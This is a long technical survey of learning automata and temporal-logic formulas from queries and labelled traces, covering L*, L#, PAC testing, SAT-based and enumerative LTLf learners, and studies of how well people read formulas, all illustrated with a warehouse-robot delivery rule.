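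In 1993, Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a better way to use the counterexample. The learner replaces its first i letters with the prefix in S that represents the state the hypothesis reaches after those letters, then asks whether the resulting trace is acceptable. At i = 0, the trace is the counterexample. When i equals the whole length, only a prefix from S remains. The hypothesis classifies these two traces the same way, but it is right about the prefix and wrong about the counterexample, so the answers differ. The answer must therefore change between some i and i + 1. The letters after the first i + 1 form a suffix that distinguishes two prefixes with equal rows.

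For ppd, the traces are ppd, ppd, pd and ε. The answer changes between the second and third traces, with the letter d left over, so d becomes a suffix. The row for pp then matches no row in S, so pp joins S. The whole run takes 16 membership queries instead of 21.

The learner can find a suitable suffix by binary search instead of trying every i, which takes a number of queries proportional to log m (*An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, 2014). On the counterexample of length 100, the learner needs 22 membership queries in total instead of 506. The lecture notes *DFA learning* give a bound of n²(k + 1) + n log m queries for this kind of learner, so long counterexamples add very few queries.

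Later algorithms also avoid filling in entries that nobody needs. L#, which Frits Vaandrager and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no table. It stores all answers in a prefix tree, much like the one RPNI builds. Two tree states are *apart* if the answers recorded so far already distinguish them. The algorithm maintains a *basis* of states that are all apart from one another, and a *frontier* of their immediate successors outside the basis. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) sets out the loop in four rules:

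- *Promotion:* if a frontier state is apart from every basis state, move it into the basis.
- *Extension:* if a basis state has no recorded successor on some letter, ask about that successor.
- *Separation:* if a frontier state could still equal either of two basis states, ask about a continuation that distinguishes those two.
- *Equivalence:* if none of these applies, build a hypothesis, check it against the tree and submit it to the teacher.

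On the delivery rule, the counterexample ppd immediately shows that pp is apart from both ε and p, so pp moves into the basis. L# then tests the suffix d only on frontier states that might be either carrying or failed. It never queries dd, od or pdd, because the answers for d, o and pd already show that these words lead to the idle state. It finishes after 13 membership queries. Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026), in *A research agenda for active automata learning*, consider L# conceptually simpler than TTT, an earlier algorithm that uses three linked trees and has the same asymptotic complexity.

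More informative answers from the teacher can save the learner more work than a better algorithm can. Many programs that read structured text report where an error occurred, which shows whether a rejected input could still have been extended into a valid one. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* adapts L* to such answers. Under the delivery rule, such a teacher would answer that p can still be extended into a valid string and that pp cannot. The two prefixes would have different rows from the start, and the first hypothesis would already be correct.

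### Testing in place of equivalence queries

In most applications the teacher is a running system. The learner answers a membership query by feeding the system a sequence of inputs and observing how it responds. Engineers have learned models of network software this way and found security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. But these tests show only what the system does, not what it should do. To learn a permission rule or a goal, the learner needs a teacher that can classify behaviour as acceptable or not, perhaps a person or a language model.

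A running system can't answer an equivalence query. Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is equivalent to an automaton. In practice, learners compare the hypothesis with the system on many test traces and treat the first disagreement as a counterexample. If they find none, they treat the hypothesis as equivalent to the system.

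Systematic test suites can make that "yes" reliable if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states. But the suite can become very large, because it grows by a factor of about k for every state the true DFA might have beyond those in the hypothesis. The lock with the 20-digit code shows why so many tests are needed, since the hypothesis that rejects everything fails only one of them.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, implemented L* in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proved properties of the running code itself. They separate two assumptions about the teacher. A *sound* teacher returns only genuine counterexamples, and a *complete* teacher accepts only correct hypotheses. Soundness is enough to prove that L* stops and that its DFA has no more states than the smallest correct one,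 so both guarantees still hold when the teacher only tests hypotheses. Only the proof that the DFA is correct needs completeness. They describe this as the first machine-checked correctness proof of the classical L*. Earlier that year, *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) formalised the query game between learner and teacher in another proof language, Agda, and applied it to L#.

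A teacher that tries random traces is sound but not complete, so L* can stop too early. When it does, its DFA always has too few states, because once the table has n different rows, it represents every Myhill–Nerode class and the DFA is correct. The DFA therefore treats different situations as the same. For example, if the tests on the warehouse robot miss ppd and every trace like it, the learner returns G(p → F d), which does not distinguish carrying from failed.

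### What random sampling guarantees

If the test traces are random, it is possible to say how wrong the final DFA might be. Angluin replaces each equivalence query with a batch of traces drawn independently from some fixed distribution and labelled correctly. The user chooses an error rate r and a failure probability f. For the i-th equivalence query, the learner draws

q = (1/r)(ln(1/f) + i ln 2)

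traces, rounded up. A hypothesis that is wrong on a fraction r or more of the distribution passes this test with probability at most (1 − r)^q, which is at most f/2^i. Adding these probabilities over all the hypotheses the learner might ever submit gives at most f.

The PAC guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − f, the final DFA is wrong on less than a fraction r of traces from that distribution. With both r and f set to 5%, the learner draws up to 74 traces to test its first hypothesis and up to 88 for its second. If Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic assumption holds, DFAs cannot be learned efficiently in this sense from random labelled traces alone. L* can learn them efficiently because it can also ask about traces of its own choosing.

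The guarantee allows serious mistakes on rare traces. Suppose G(p → F d) gives the wrong verdict on 1% of the warehouse's traces. The chance that 74 random traces include none of these is 0.99^74, or about 48%, so the learner stops with the faulty two-state rule nearly half the time. The guarantee still holds, because 1% is less than 5%. Lowering r doesn't help if the gripper locks and the tests come from the robot's own logs, which then never contain ppd. The learner could still ask about ppd, but its first table is closed and consistent without that trace, so nothing prompts it to.

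The lock is a more extreme case. If all codes are equally likely in the sample, the DFA that rejects everything is wrong on about one code in a million. It easily passes the test and satisfies the PAC criterion, although it rejects the only acceptable trace. The error rate on ordinary traces is therefore a poor measure of success for a rule that forbids something rare and catastrophic. The tester can do better by deliberately including dangerous traces, but must know in advance what they look like.

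### Teachers that give advice

The user often knows part of the rule before learning starts. Fica and Otop let the user express this knowledge as rewriting rules. A rule l → r means that replacing l with r anywhere in a trace never changes the verdict. For the delivery robot, o → ε would mean that other events make no difference. The learner simplifies each trace before asking about it and reuses the answer if it has already asked about the simplified trace. The rule o → ε alone cuts the membership queries in the worked run from 21 to 13.

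Advice can also replace an equivalence query. Before submitting a hypothesis, the learner checks, for each rule l → r, whether l and r lead to the same state from every starting state. Suppose the user adds the rule ppd → pp, because a delivery can't repair two pickups in a row. The first hypothesis violates this rule because it accepts ppd and rejects pp. The learner has already recorded pp as unacceptable, so ppd must be unacceptable too, which gives the learner a counterexample without asking the teacher.

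How much this saves depends on the kind of advice. Fica and Otop tested the method on artificial automata. When the advice stated that repeating one particular letter has no effect, the learner asked on average 15% fewer equivalence queries and 5% fewer membership queries, though in some runs it asked more membership queries than without advice. The savings were much larger for systems made of two independent parts, where the advice stated that the order of events in different parts doesn't matter. For one such system with 924 states, equivalence queries fell from 268 to 4 and membership queries from about 3.7 million to 1.3 million. *Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting* (2026) extends the method to tree-shaped data and also considers teachers such as language models, for which each equivalence query becomes many membership queries.

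This assumes that the advice is true. Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the learner from finding the target. Suppose an engineer believes that a repeated pickup signal is only sensor noise and adds the rule pp → p. The learner simplifies ppd to pd and records ppd as acceptable without asking the teacher. A teacher that answers equivalence queries correctly will keep returning ppd as a counterexample, but the learner will keep using its stored answer. If tests replace the equivalence queries and their traces are simplified in the same way, no contradiction appears, and the learner returns the incorrect formula G(p → F d). Checking a sample of the inferred answers against the teacher would expose the mistake, but would use up some of the saved queries.

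### Teachers that do not know every answer

A teacher may be unable to answer a membership query because the rule is not fully settled. If the warehouse manager has not decided whether a shift may end with an object in the gripper, a specification that accepts p and one that rejects it are both satisfactory, so the teacher should answer "don't know" to a membership query about p.

*Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) defines a teacher for this situation. It answers yes or no only if the trace belongs to all the satisfactory languages or to none of them. Otherwise it may still tell the learner that if one trace is acceptable, so is another. For example, the manager can't say whether p is acceptable, but can say that if p is, then po is too. Instead of making an equivalence query, the learner asks whether its hypothesis is one of the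 satisfactory languages. A counterexample may be a single trace, or a pair of traces that violates such an implication.

The learner leaves the unknown entries of its observation table blank. It represents each blank as a true-or-false variable and each connection as a logical constraint, then uses a SAT solver to search for values that yield a usable table. Stan and colleagues note that counting every "don't know" as a no, though simpler, can fail because it aims for the strictest satisfactory language, which may not be regular even when a more permissive one is.

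They designed the method for proving that distributed computer systems are safe, where any satisfactory language will do, but a manager may care which one is learned. The learner can return either version of the delivery rule and isn't guaranteed to return the smaller automaton, so the question the manager left undecided is settled by whichever answer the solver happens to find. When learning a goal, it would be sensible to show the manager which blanks the solver filled in.

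### Obstacles in practice

Fortz and colleagues organise 35 open challenges under four questions: which types of model can be learned, what makes a learned model useful, in which settings the methods apply, and what is needed to use them on real systems. Surveys have described many of the practical obstacles since 2011. Someone has to choose the letters and build an interface that turns them into real inputs. The system must return to its starting state before each membership query, which is simple for a program but slow for a warehouse robot, and sometimes impossible. Real systems are noisy and may respond differently to the same inputs, but L* treats every answer as final. Equivalence testing also remains a problem, and according to recent surveys, the algorithms and tools are still too immature for a large class of systems.

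Alphabet size is another limit. Henry, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement*, put the practical ceiling at a few hundred input and output symbols. Ten propositions already give 1,024 letters if every combination can occur. Their method learns a system as several small automata running in parallel, each using only some of the letters, and works out during learning which letters belong together. On more than 630 test systems, this took up to 100,000 times fewer membership queries than learning the whole system at once.

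A specification made up of several separate rules has a similar structure and raises a difficulty that Henry and colleagues also had to solve. A trace is accepted only if it satisfies every part, so a rejection shows that at least one part was violated but not which one. Their learner therefore sometimes attributes a rejection to the wrong part and has to backtrack. The method also requires every beginning of an allowed trace to be allowed, so it would need changes before it could learn the delivery rule, which accepts pd but rejects p.

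## Finding a temporal-logic formula that fits labelled traces

A learner can fit the labels with an LTLf formula instead of an automaton. Bathie and colleagues define the problem as finding a smallest formula that is true of every trace in a finite set P of positive traces and of none in a finite set N of negative ones, where P and N have no trace in common. The size of a formula is the number of symbols in it, not counting brackets, so the delivery rule G(p → X(¬p U d)) has size 8.

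Take the five warehouse traces again, with pd, d and pod as positive and p and ppd as negative, and build formulas from p, d, o and the operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U. No formula of size 4 or less fits these labels, but at least two formulas of size 5 do:

- p → X¬p: if the first event is a pickup, there is a second event and it is not a pickup.
- d ∨ X¬p: the first event is a delivery, or there is a second event and it is not a pickup.

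Neither formula is the delivery rule, because both ignore everything after the second event. Only the first accepts the trace o. A learner that can ask questions could therefore rule one out by asking about o, the kind of query that *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) studies, but a fixed sample gives no basis for choosing between them. Which formula is smallest also depends on the operators allowed. If weak next is available as a single symbol, a formula of size 4 fits.

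### Why a formula, and why a small one

The main argument for formulas is that people can read them. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, point out that automata often have too many states and transitions for a person to follow. Three propositions give eight letters, so even the three-state DFA for p U q has 24 transitions. A program can still translate a learned formula into a DFA when it needs one. Camacho and McIlraith cite LTL's wide use by non-experts as evidence that it is readable, but the mistakes in Greenman and colleagues' survey suggest that people can use a notation without understanding it well.

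Some formula always fits, however many traces there are, because a formula can list the positive ones. The formula p ∧ X(d ∧ ¬X true) describes the trace pd exactly, since ¬X true means that there is no next step. Joining one such formula for each positive trace with "or" gives a formula that accepts exactly those traces. This formula fits every label but does not generalise to new traces, so the definition has to require a small formula.

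A small formula can separate positive from negative traces without describing the agent's goal. Camacho and McIlraith generated plans for an agent that ships five orders, with four behaviours that each ship the orders in a different fixed sequence. Their learner had to separate one behaviour from the other three. It did so accurately from a few examples of each, usually with a formula of size 3. One formula with a perfect score required only that order 5 stay unshipped until a certain number of stacks was available, which doesn't describe the sequence in which the agent shipped the orders.

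### Searching with a SAT solver

Neider and Gavran, in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), turned the search into a series of problems for a SAT solver, one for each size n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, the solver tries to fill in a blank formula with n numbered nodes, of which node n is the whole formula. The encoding has three kinds of variable:

- x(i, s) is true if node i carries the symbol s, which is a proposition or an operator.
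- l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right operand of node i.
- y(i, t, w) is true if the part of the formula at node i is true at step t of trace w.

One group of constraints ensures that the nodes make up a well-formed formula. Each node has exactly one symbol and the right number of operands, and operands have lower numbers than the node that uses them, which rules out loops. A second group encodes the meaning of the operators. If node i is X with operand j, then y(i, t, w) must equal y(j, t + 1, w), except at the last step, where it must be false. If node i is U with operands j and k, it is true at step t exactly when k is true at t, or when j is true at t and node i is true at t + 1. Finally, node n must be true at step 1 of every positive trace and false at step 1 of every negative one.

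For p → X¬p, the solver would fill in these truth values on two of the warehouse traces:

| Node | Subformula | Steps of pod | Steps of ppd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 2 | ¬p | 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 3 | X¬p | 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 4 | p → X¬p | 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

Four nodes are enough because both occurrences of p share node 1, so this method measures a formula's size by its number of distinct subformulas, not its number of symbols. If the solver proves that no solution with n nodes exists, the learner tries n + 1, so the first formula it finds is a smallest one.

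Neider and Gavran worked with infinite traces that end in a repeating loop. Camacho and McIlraith worked with finite traces and learned an *alternating automaton*, which can split into several copies that must all succeed. The automaton has one state for each subformula, and Neider and Roy note that the resulting encoding is almost identical to Neider and Gavran's.

The number of y variables is the number of nodes times the total length of the traces, so 100 traces of 50 steps and ten nodes need 50,000. In Camacho and McIlraith's tests, formulas above size 8 took much more effort. Neider and Gavran therefore also offered a faster method, which finds small formulas and arranges them in a decision tree. The tree fits all the labels but may be larger than necessary.

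### Enumerating formulas

Other learners generate formulas in order of size instead of using a general-purpose solver. Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger published a fast version for graphics processors in 2024. It stores each formula as rows of bits like those in the table above, one row per trace. Computing the rows of a larger formula takes only a few machine operations. For example, applying X shifts every row one place to the left.

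If two formulas have the same rows on every trace in the sample, the learner keeps only one of them. This loses no solutions, because replacing the discarded formula with the kept one inside a larger formula doesn't change how the larger formula behaves on the sample. The first bit of a row is the verdict on the trace, but the learner must compare whole rows. In the table, X¬p and p → X¬p have the same first bits on both traces, but putting G in front of them separates them, because G(p → X¬p) is true of pod and GX¬p is false of every trace.

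Even so, the number of formulas grows exponentially with size, and Bathie and colleagues could not enumerate much beyond size 8. One way to reach larger formulas is to search only those of a particular shape. Scarlet, a tool by Raha and colleagues, looks for patterns such as "q happens, and later r happens" that occur in some traces but not in others, then combines them. It searches a fragment of temporal logic that has no until operator, so it can't return the delivery rule as written.

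### Combining formulas with Boolean set cover

Bathie and colleagues' tool, Bolt, enumerates all formulas up to size 8 and, if none fits, combines them using only "and" and "or". To do this, Bolt treats each formula as the set of traces it accepts. The task, which they call *Boolean set cover*, is to build exactly the set P from these sets by intersection and union, with the smallest total formula size.

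In the warehouse sample, suppose the learner stops enumerating formulas at size 3. It has already found d, which accepts only the trace d, and X¬p, which accepts pd and pod. Together they accept every trace in P and no negative trace, so the learner can combine them into d ∨ X¬p, which has size 5, without enumerating sizes 4 and 5.

A solution exists if and only if, for each pair of a positive and a negative trace, some stored formula accepts the first and rejects the second. Finding the smallest solution is NP-complete, so Bolt approximates in three steps:

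1. It discards *dominated* formulas. One formula dominates another if it is no larger and classifies correctly every trace that the other does. Comparing all pairs would take too long, so Bolt compares each formula only with the few most accurate ones of each size.
2. It builds combinations in order of size, keeping only the 100 most accurate at each size.
3. If this fails, it splits the larger of P and N in half, solves the two smaller problems, and joins the answers with "or" if it split P or "and" if it split N.

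The third step guarantees that Bolt finds a combination if one exists, but not that the combination is the smallest.

Bathie and colleagues collected 15,595 learning tasks, with traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps and between 5 and 100 traces for each label. With a limit of one minute per task, Bolt solved 14,374 of them and Scarlet solved 11,468. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. Scarlet did better on a family of tasks that suits its fragment of temporal logic, solving 1,304 of 1,800 against Bolt's 1,082. The graphics-processor tool can't handle traces of 64 steps or more. On the remaining 11,038 tasks, it solved 10,948, while Bolt solved 10,259 using a single ordinary processor.

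These tests measure time and size, not whether a tool recovered the formula that generated the traces. More than half of the tasks come from one family of random conjunctions. The tests show that search is less of an obstacle than it was for samples of this kind, but not whether the smallest formula is the right one.

### Neural networks

A neural network can search for a formula by gradually adjusting its weights instead of trying formulas one at a time. Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*, trained a network to classify traces, rounded its internal values to true or false, and converted the resulting truth table into a formula. On random formulas, this scaled to larger sizes than earlier methods and stayed accurate with noisy data. Later designs treat a trace as a chain of nodes that pass information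 about the truth of subformulas to one another. Neider and Roy's survey lists these as not guaranteeing that the formula fits the sample. In some of them, the extracted formula may not even match the network it came from. Wan and colleagues addressed this problem by constraining the network's weights so that a formula can always be read off.

Work on *fuzzy* LTLf, in which truth values range from 0 to 1, usually solves a different problem from finding a formula. In *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies the formula, and a network learns from labelled sequences of images which event each image shows. The paper reports that the definition of fuzzy "and" and "or" affects accuracy, and that only one of the three definitions studied, the Gödel semantics, preserves all the usual equivalences between temporal operators. A method that learned formulas by fuzzy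 logic would also have to choose a definition.

### How hard the problem is

Fijalkow and Lagarde (*The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, 2021) and later researchers showed that deciding whether any formula of a given size fits a sample is NP-complete, even for restricted fragments of LTLf. According to ten Cate and colleagues, this holds for almost all the standard fragments.

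A short argument shows why hardness is so widespread. Suppose a company wants to serve every town from as few depots as possible, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. Each depot becomes a proposition, and every trace has a single step. In the only positive trace, every proposition is true. Each town has a negative trace in which the depots serving it are false and all others are true. A formula that rejects a town's trace must mention at least one depot serving that town, because otherwise it would have the same value on that trace as on the positive one. The depots mentioned in a fitting formula therefore serve every town. Conversely, if k depots serve every town, joining their propositions with "and" gives a fitting formula of size 2k − 1, and no formula mentioning k propositions can be smaller. The propositions in a smallest fitting formula therefore give a smallest set of depots, so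 finding such a formula is NP-hard too.

The argument uses no temporal operators, so it applies to every fragment that includes "and", but it needs an unlimited supply of propositions. It also implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient learner can always find a formula within a constant factor of the smallest size, because the depot problem has no efficient constant-factor approximation.

### Mistaken labels and faulty recordings

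If a label is wrong, a learner that must fit every label will add symbols to the formula to accommodate the mistake. The usual remedy is to look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen fraction of the traces. Gaglione and colleagues used a MaxSAT solver for this, as Neider and Roy describe. The solver must satisfy the constraints on the formula's form, and it satisfies as many as it can of the constraints that tie the formula to the labels.

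Letting the learner misclassify some traces is dangerous when violations are rare, because it can't distinguish a mislabelled trace from a rare but genuine violation. If it may misclassify one of the five warehouse traces, it returns F d, "there is a delivery", which misclassifies only ppd. But ppd was correctly labelled, and it was the only trace with a second pickup before a delivery.

Recordings can be wrong even when the labels are right. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for sensors that miss events or report ones that didn't happen. It replaces each recorded trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k truth values, and the formula has to correctly classify at least one trace in each group. The groups grow quickly with k. A trace with 50 steps and three propositions has a group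 of 151 traces for k = 1 and 11,326 for k = 2.

Their results are modest. For an air-conditioning system, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the cooling is on at the next step. In three of four tests, the learner returned "whenever the cooling is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the implication and omits the temperature. In six further tests, it recovered part of the true formula five times but never all of it. Its formulas were mostly closer to the true formula than those from a method that assumes the recordings are correct, but they usually took longer to find.

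The method also discards evidence. With k = 1, the trace ppd might be a faulty record of two pickups and no delivery. F d rejects that version, so it fits the whole warehouse sample.

### Positive traces alone

Because "true" fits any set of positive traces, Roy and colleagues look for a strict formula instead of the smallest one, as Neider and Roy describe. The user sets a maximum size, and the learner searches within it for a formula that is true of every positive trace and as strict as possible, meaning that no other formula within the limit also fits and accepts fewer traces. The learner starts with any formula that fits, generates a negative example that pushes it towards a stricter one, and repeats until no stricter formula within the limit fits.

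The size limit keeps the learner from simply listing the recorded traces. It also leaves finitely many candidate languages, so positive traces can in principle identify the right one despite Gold's theorem.

There can be more than one strictest formula. For pd, d and pod with a limit of 3, GF d ("the last event is a delivery") and ¬X p ("the second event is not a pickup") are both strictest, and neither implies the other. A more serious problem is that the strictest formula can describe the agent's habits instead of what is permitted, as it does when a learner with a large enough limit is given a log that contains only pood.

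### Constraints from the user

Users often know roughly what kind of rule they want. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents Atlas, a tool that lets them state both conditions on the form of the formula and goals to optimise, such as mentioning certain propositions as often as possible. Atlas translates these and the traces into a MaxSAT problem.

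One example is an algorithm that should stop two processes from entering a critical section of code at the same time. From a recorded run, an unconstrained learner may return a formula stating that process 0 begins at its first instruction. This is true of every run, so adding more positive traces won't rule it out. The user then asks for a formula of the form Gφ, with no temporal operators in φ and as many mentions of the two critical sections as possible. Atlas returns the rule that the processes are never both in the critical section. The traces confirm this rule, though most of it came from the user's request.

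For the delivery robot, a much weaker hint is enough. If po and popd are added to the original five traces and labelled unacceptable, a learner without constraints still chooses p → X(o U d) over the delivery rule. That formula constrains only what follows a pickup at the very start. If the user also requires the form G(p → …), meaning that something must hold after every pickup, the smallest formula that fills the gap is X(o U d). Because exactly one event happens at each step, o U d and ¬p U d are equivalent, so the learner has found the delivery rule from seven traces. Instead of giving the hint, the user could add another well-chosen trace, such as dp labelled unacceptable, which rules out p → X(o U d).

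Zhang and colleagues compared Atlas with Neider and Gavran's tool and with LTLSketcher, which completes partly written formulas. On 138 constrained problems, with three minutes per problem, Atlas solved 113, Neider and Gavran's tool 35 and LTLSketcher 13. The other tools can't express all these constraints, so the comparison mainly shows how rarely a learner finds the intended formula without the constraints. The 138 problems also came from use cases that Zhang and colleagues built to demonstrate Atlas. On 485 problems without constraints, Atlas was at least as fast as Neider and Gavran's tool in 86% of cases.

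### When examples single out one formula

Searching for the smallest formula would matter less if a good enough sample left only one candidate. Ten Cate and colleagues worked out exactly when this is possible. A finite set of examples *uniquely characterises* a formula within a fragment if every other formula in the fragment that fits the examples is equivalent to it. For instance, the positive trace pd and the negative traces od and po uniquely characterise p ∧ X d among formulas built with only "and" and X. If the fragment also has "or", they no longer do, because (p ∧ X d) ∨ XX p fits as well: none of the three traces has a third step. Adding longer traces does not help, since a formula can always refer to a step beyond the end of the longest one.

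Ten Cate and colleagues examined every combination of the usual operators, for finite traces and two or more propositions. They found that only fragments contained in one of six small ones have, for every formula, a finite set of labelled traces that singles it out. Only one of the six includes "and", and it has no "or", "not" or until. Every fragment with until contains at least one formula that has no such set, as does every fragment with a temporal operator and all the Boolean connectives. A finite sample therefore can't be relied on to single out a formula in full LTLf.

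A *schematic example* is more informative than an ordinary labelled trace because it labels a whole pattern of traces at once. For example, labelling the pattern o\*d (any number of o's, then a d) as positive excludes every rule of the form "a delivery happens within k steps", which no finite set of ordinary traces can do. Ten Cate and colleagues proved that finitely many schematic examples are enough to characterise any formula built from "and", "or" and "at some later step". They believe, but have not proved, that this fails for the whole of LTLf.

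A preference for small formulas also lets a finite set of traces identify the target, up to equivalence. Only finitely many formulas are no larger than the target, and a single trace on which the two disagree rules out each one that isn't equivalent to it. A learner that always returns a smallest formula therefore has a characteristic sample for every LTLf formula, even though larger formulas may also fit that sample. The sample needs at most exponentially many traces in the size of the formula. Camacho and McIlraith contrast this with L\*, which may need doubly exponentially many because the DFA can be that large. In their experiments, seven well-chosen traces were enough to learn p U q, compared with 22 in a characteristic sample for its DFA. But the guarantee depends on the traces being chosen by someone who knows the target, and on the target being written in the operators that make it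 short.

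## People and language models as the teacher

If only the warehouse manager knows the delivery rule, no program can look up whether ppd is acceptable. The manager, or a language model on the manager's behalf, has to answer the learner's questions. The manager has to judge only one trace for a membership query, but has to read and check a whole automaton or formula for an equivalence query.

### How well people read formulas

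Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested people who had already studied LTL. After a first round to develop the questions, they surveyed 57 students, 29 researchers and a further 11 students who reasoned aloud. The two student groups got 23% and 24% of answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Translating English into formulas was harder, with both student groups wrong 47% of the time and the researchers 28%.

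Two of the common mistakes would lead people to miswrite or misread the delivery rule. Many people left out a G, which would turn the rule into p → X(¬p U d) and make it apply only to a pickup at the start. Many, including about half of the 57 students, also read "until" as if its second part never had to happen. Someone who reads it this way would think the rule accepts po, and so lets the robot end its shift with an object in its gripper.

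In 2024, Greenman and colleagues ran similar tests, using finite traces for people who knew LTLf and infinite traces for beginners. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Who answered | Judging whether a trace fits a formula | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course using LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
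| People around the LTLf symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Every group found judging a trace the easiest of the three tasks and writing a formula the hardest. The table doesn't show that experts do worse than students, because the questions differed between groups and the people at the symposium were short of time.

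Someone checking a learned formula has to consider everything it allows, which takes more than describing it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds numerical thresholds and time limits. They asked 62 people whether every plan that satisfied a given specification would win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that the specification was valid (every such plan would win), that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfying it would lose. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. When a specification allowed a losing plan, participants were wrong more than half the time.

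Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole explanation. Participants who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 who knew most were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

These results weaken the main argument for learning formulas instead of automata, which is that people can read formulas. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim about temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

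A person can therefore often judge a single trace but can seldom confirm that a whole formula is correct. The manager's task also differs slightly from the one in the table, because the manager labels a trace by comparing it with what they want. This requires no logic, but the manager does need a settled idea of the rule.

### Distinguishing queries

Rajarshi Roy and Xiaowei Huang designed a learner for LTLf that never asks an equivalence query. Their paper, *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, uses the delivery rule as its worked example. The learner proceeds as follows:

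1. Ask the teacher to label a few initial traces.
2. List every formula up to a small size that fits the labels, and take a smallest one as the hypothesis.
3. Pick a rival from the list and search for a trace that one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects. If there is no such trace, the formulas are equivalent, so drop the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the trace, and delete every formula that misclassifies it. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
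5. Return to step 3 until no remaining rival differs from the hypothesis. Then add the formulas of the next size that fit all the labels, and continue up to a fixed maximum size.

In step 3's search, the learner first tries all short traces. If none separates the two formulas, it goes through longer traces letter by letter and tracks what each formula still requires, much as the states idle, carrying and failed do for the delivery rule.

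At one point in the worked example, the hypothesis is G(p → F X d), which lets one delivery at the end serve several pickups. The rival is the delivery rule. The learner asks about ppd, and the teacher rejects it, so the delivery rule becomes the new hypothesis.

If the target is in the class of formulas searched and every label is correct, the learner ends with a formula equivalent to the target. The target agrees with every label, so the learner never deletes it, and the learner stops only when all the remaining formulas are equivalent to the hypothesis. After each query, the learner deletes at least one formula and all its equivalents, so the number of queries after the initial sample is smaller than the number of different languages in the class.

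The learner cannot check whether the target formula is in the class it searches. The two formulas it compares always disagree about the trace, so either answer rules out only one of them. Once the learner has a hypothesis, it therefore always has a candidate left, and it will return a formula that fits every label even if the target is too large to be in the class.

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 targets, using as the teacher a program that evaluates the target formula and never makes a mistake. For 20 targets, the learner could query any trace. The other 16 came from four small simulated worlds, such as one where a taxi collects a passenger, and the learner could query only traces that were possible there. It succeeded in all 180 runs. Including an initial sample of ten traces, it needed an average of 16.2 labels when it could query any trace and 12.5 in the simulated worlds. Targets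 of size 7, which is the size of the delivery rule if ¬p counts as one symbol, took 20.9 labels on average and at most 32, although the learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas.

A manager could plausibly label 20 or 30 traces, but the tests made learning easier by always limiting formula size to one more than the target's size, which a real learner wouldn't know. Raising the limit by one more increased the running time for a size-7 target from about 8 seconds to 70. In a simulated world, a formula also only had to agree with the target on every trace possible there to count as a success. In the taxi world, "the passenger is delivered" therefore counts as the same goal as "the passenger is picked up and later delivered".

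The learner also has to compare the hypothesis with all its rivals. When it stopped after finding no difference between the hypothesis and three rivals, it succeeded in 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in the simulated worlds, depending on how it chose the three. Random testing, the basis of PAC guarantees, rarely exposed these failures, catching only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas with 60 random traces per formula.

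### Hints in ordinary language

The teacher may also be able to say what is wrong with a trace. Roy and Huang's learner can ask general questions, such as whether something required is missing, and then ask for the requirement. The manager might reply that a delivery must follow every pickup, which becomes the formula G(p → F d). This formula is weaker than the delivery rule, but in the worked example it reduces the number of queries from 20 to 16.

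The learner can use a hint to decide which rivals to compare first or to restrict the formulas it considers. When it used hints only to order the rivals, even incorrect hints did no harm, and all 180 runs succeeded. Restricting the search with correct hints reduced the average number of queries by 10% to 16%, but restricting it with incorrect hints often prevented the learner from finding the target. With a wrong answer to the general questions, it succeeded in 74 of 100 runs with arbitrary traces and 43 of 80 in the simulated worlds. With a wrong requirement, it succeeded in 58 of 100.

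Suppose the manager, thinking of a normal shift, says that every shift should include a delivery. The delivery rule doesn't require this, since it accepts ooo. The learner first considers only formulas that reject ooo, and if one of them fits the labels, it considers no others. Because these formulas all reject ooo, the learner never asks about it. The mistake can be revealed only if the initial sample contains an acceptable trace without a delivery.

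Roy and Huang assumed that each hint is translated correctly into a formula. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether language models can translate people's explanations into a form that helps a program learn LTL from demonstrations.

### Real people judging traces

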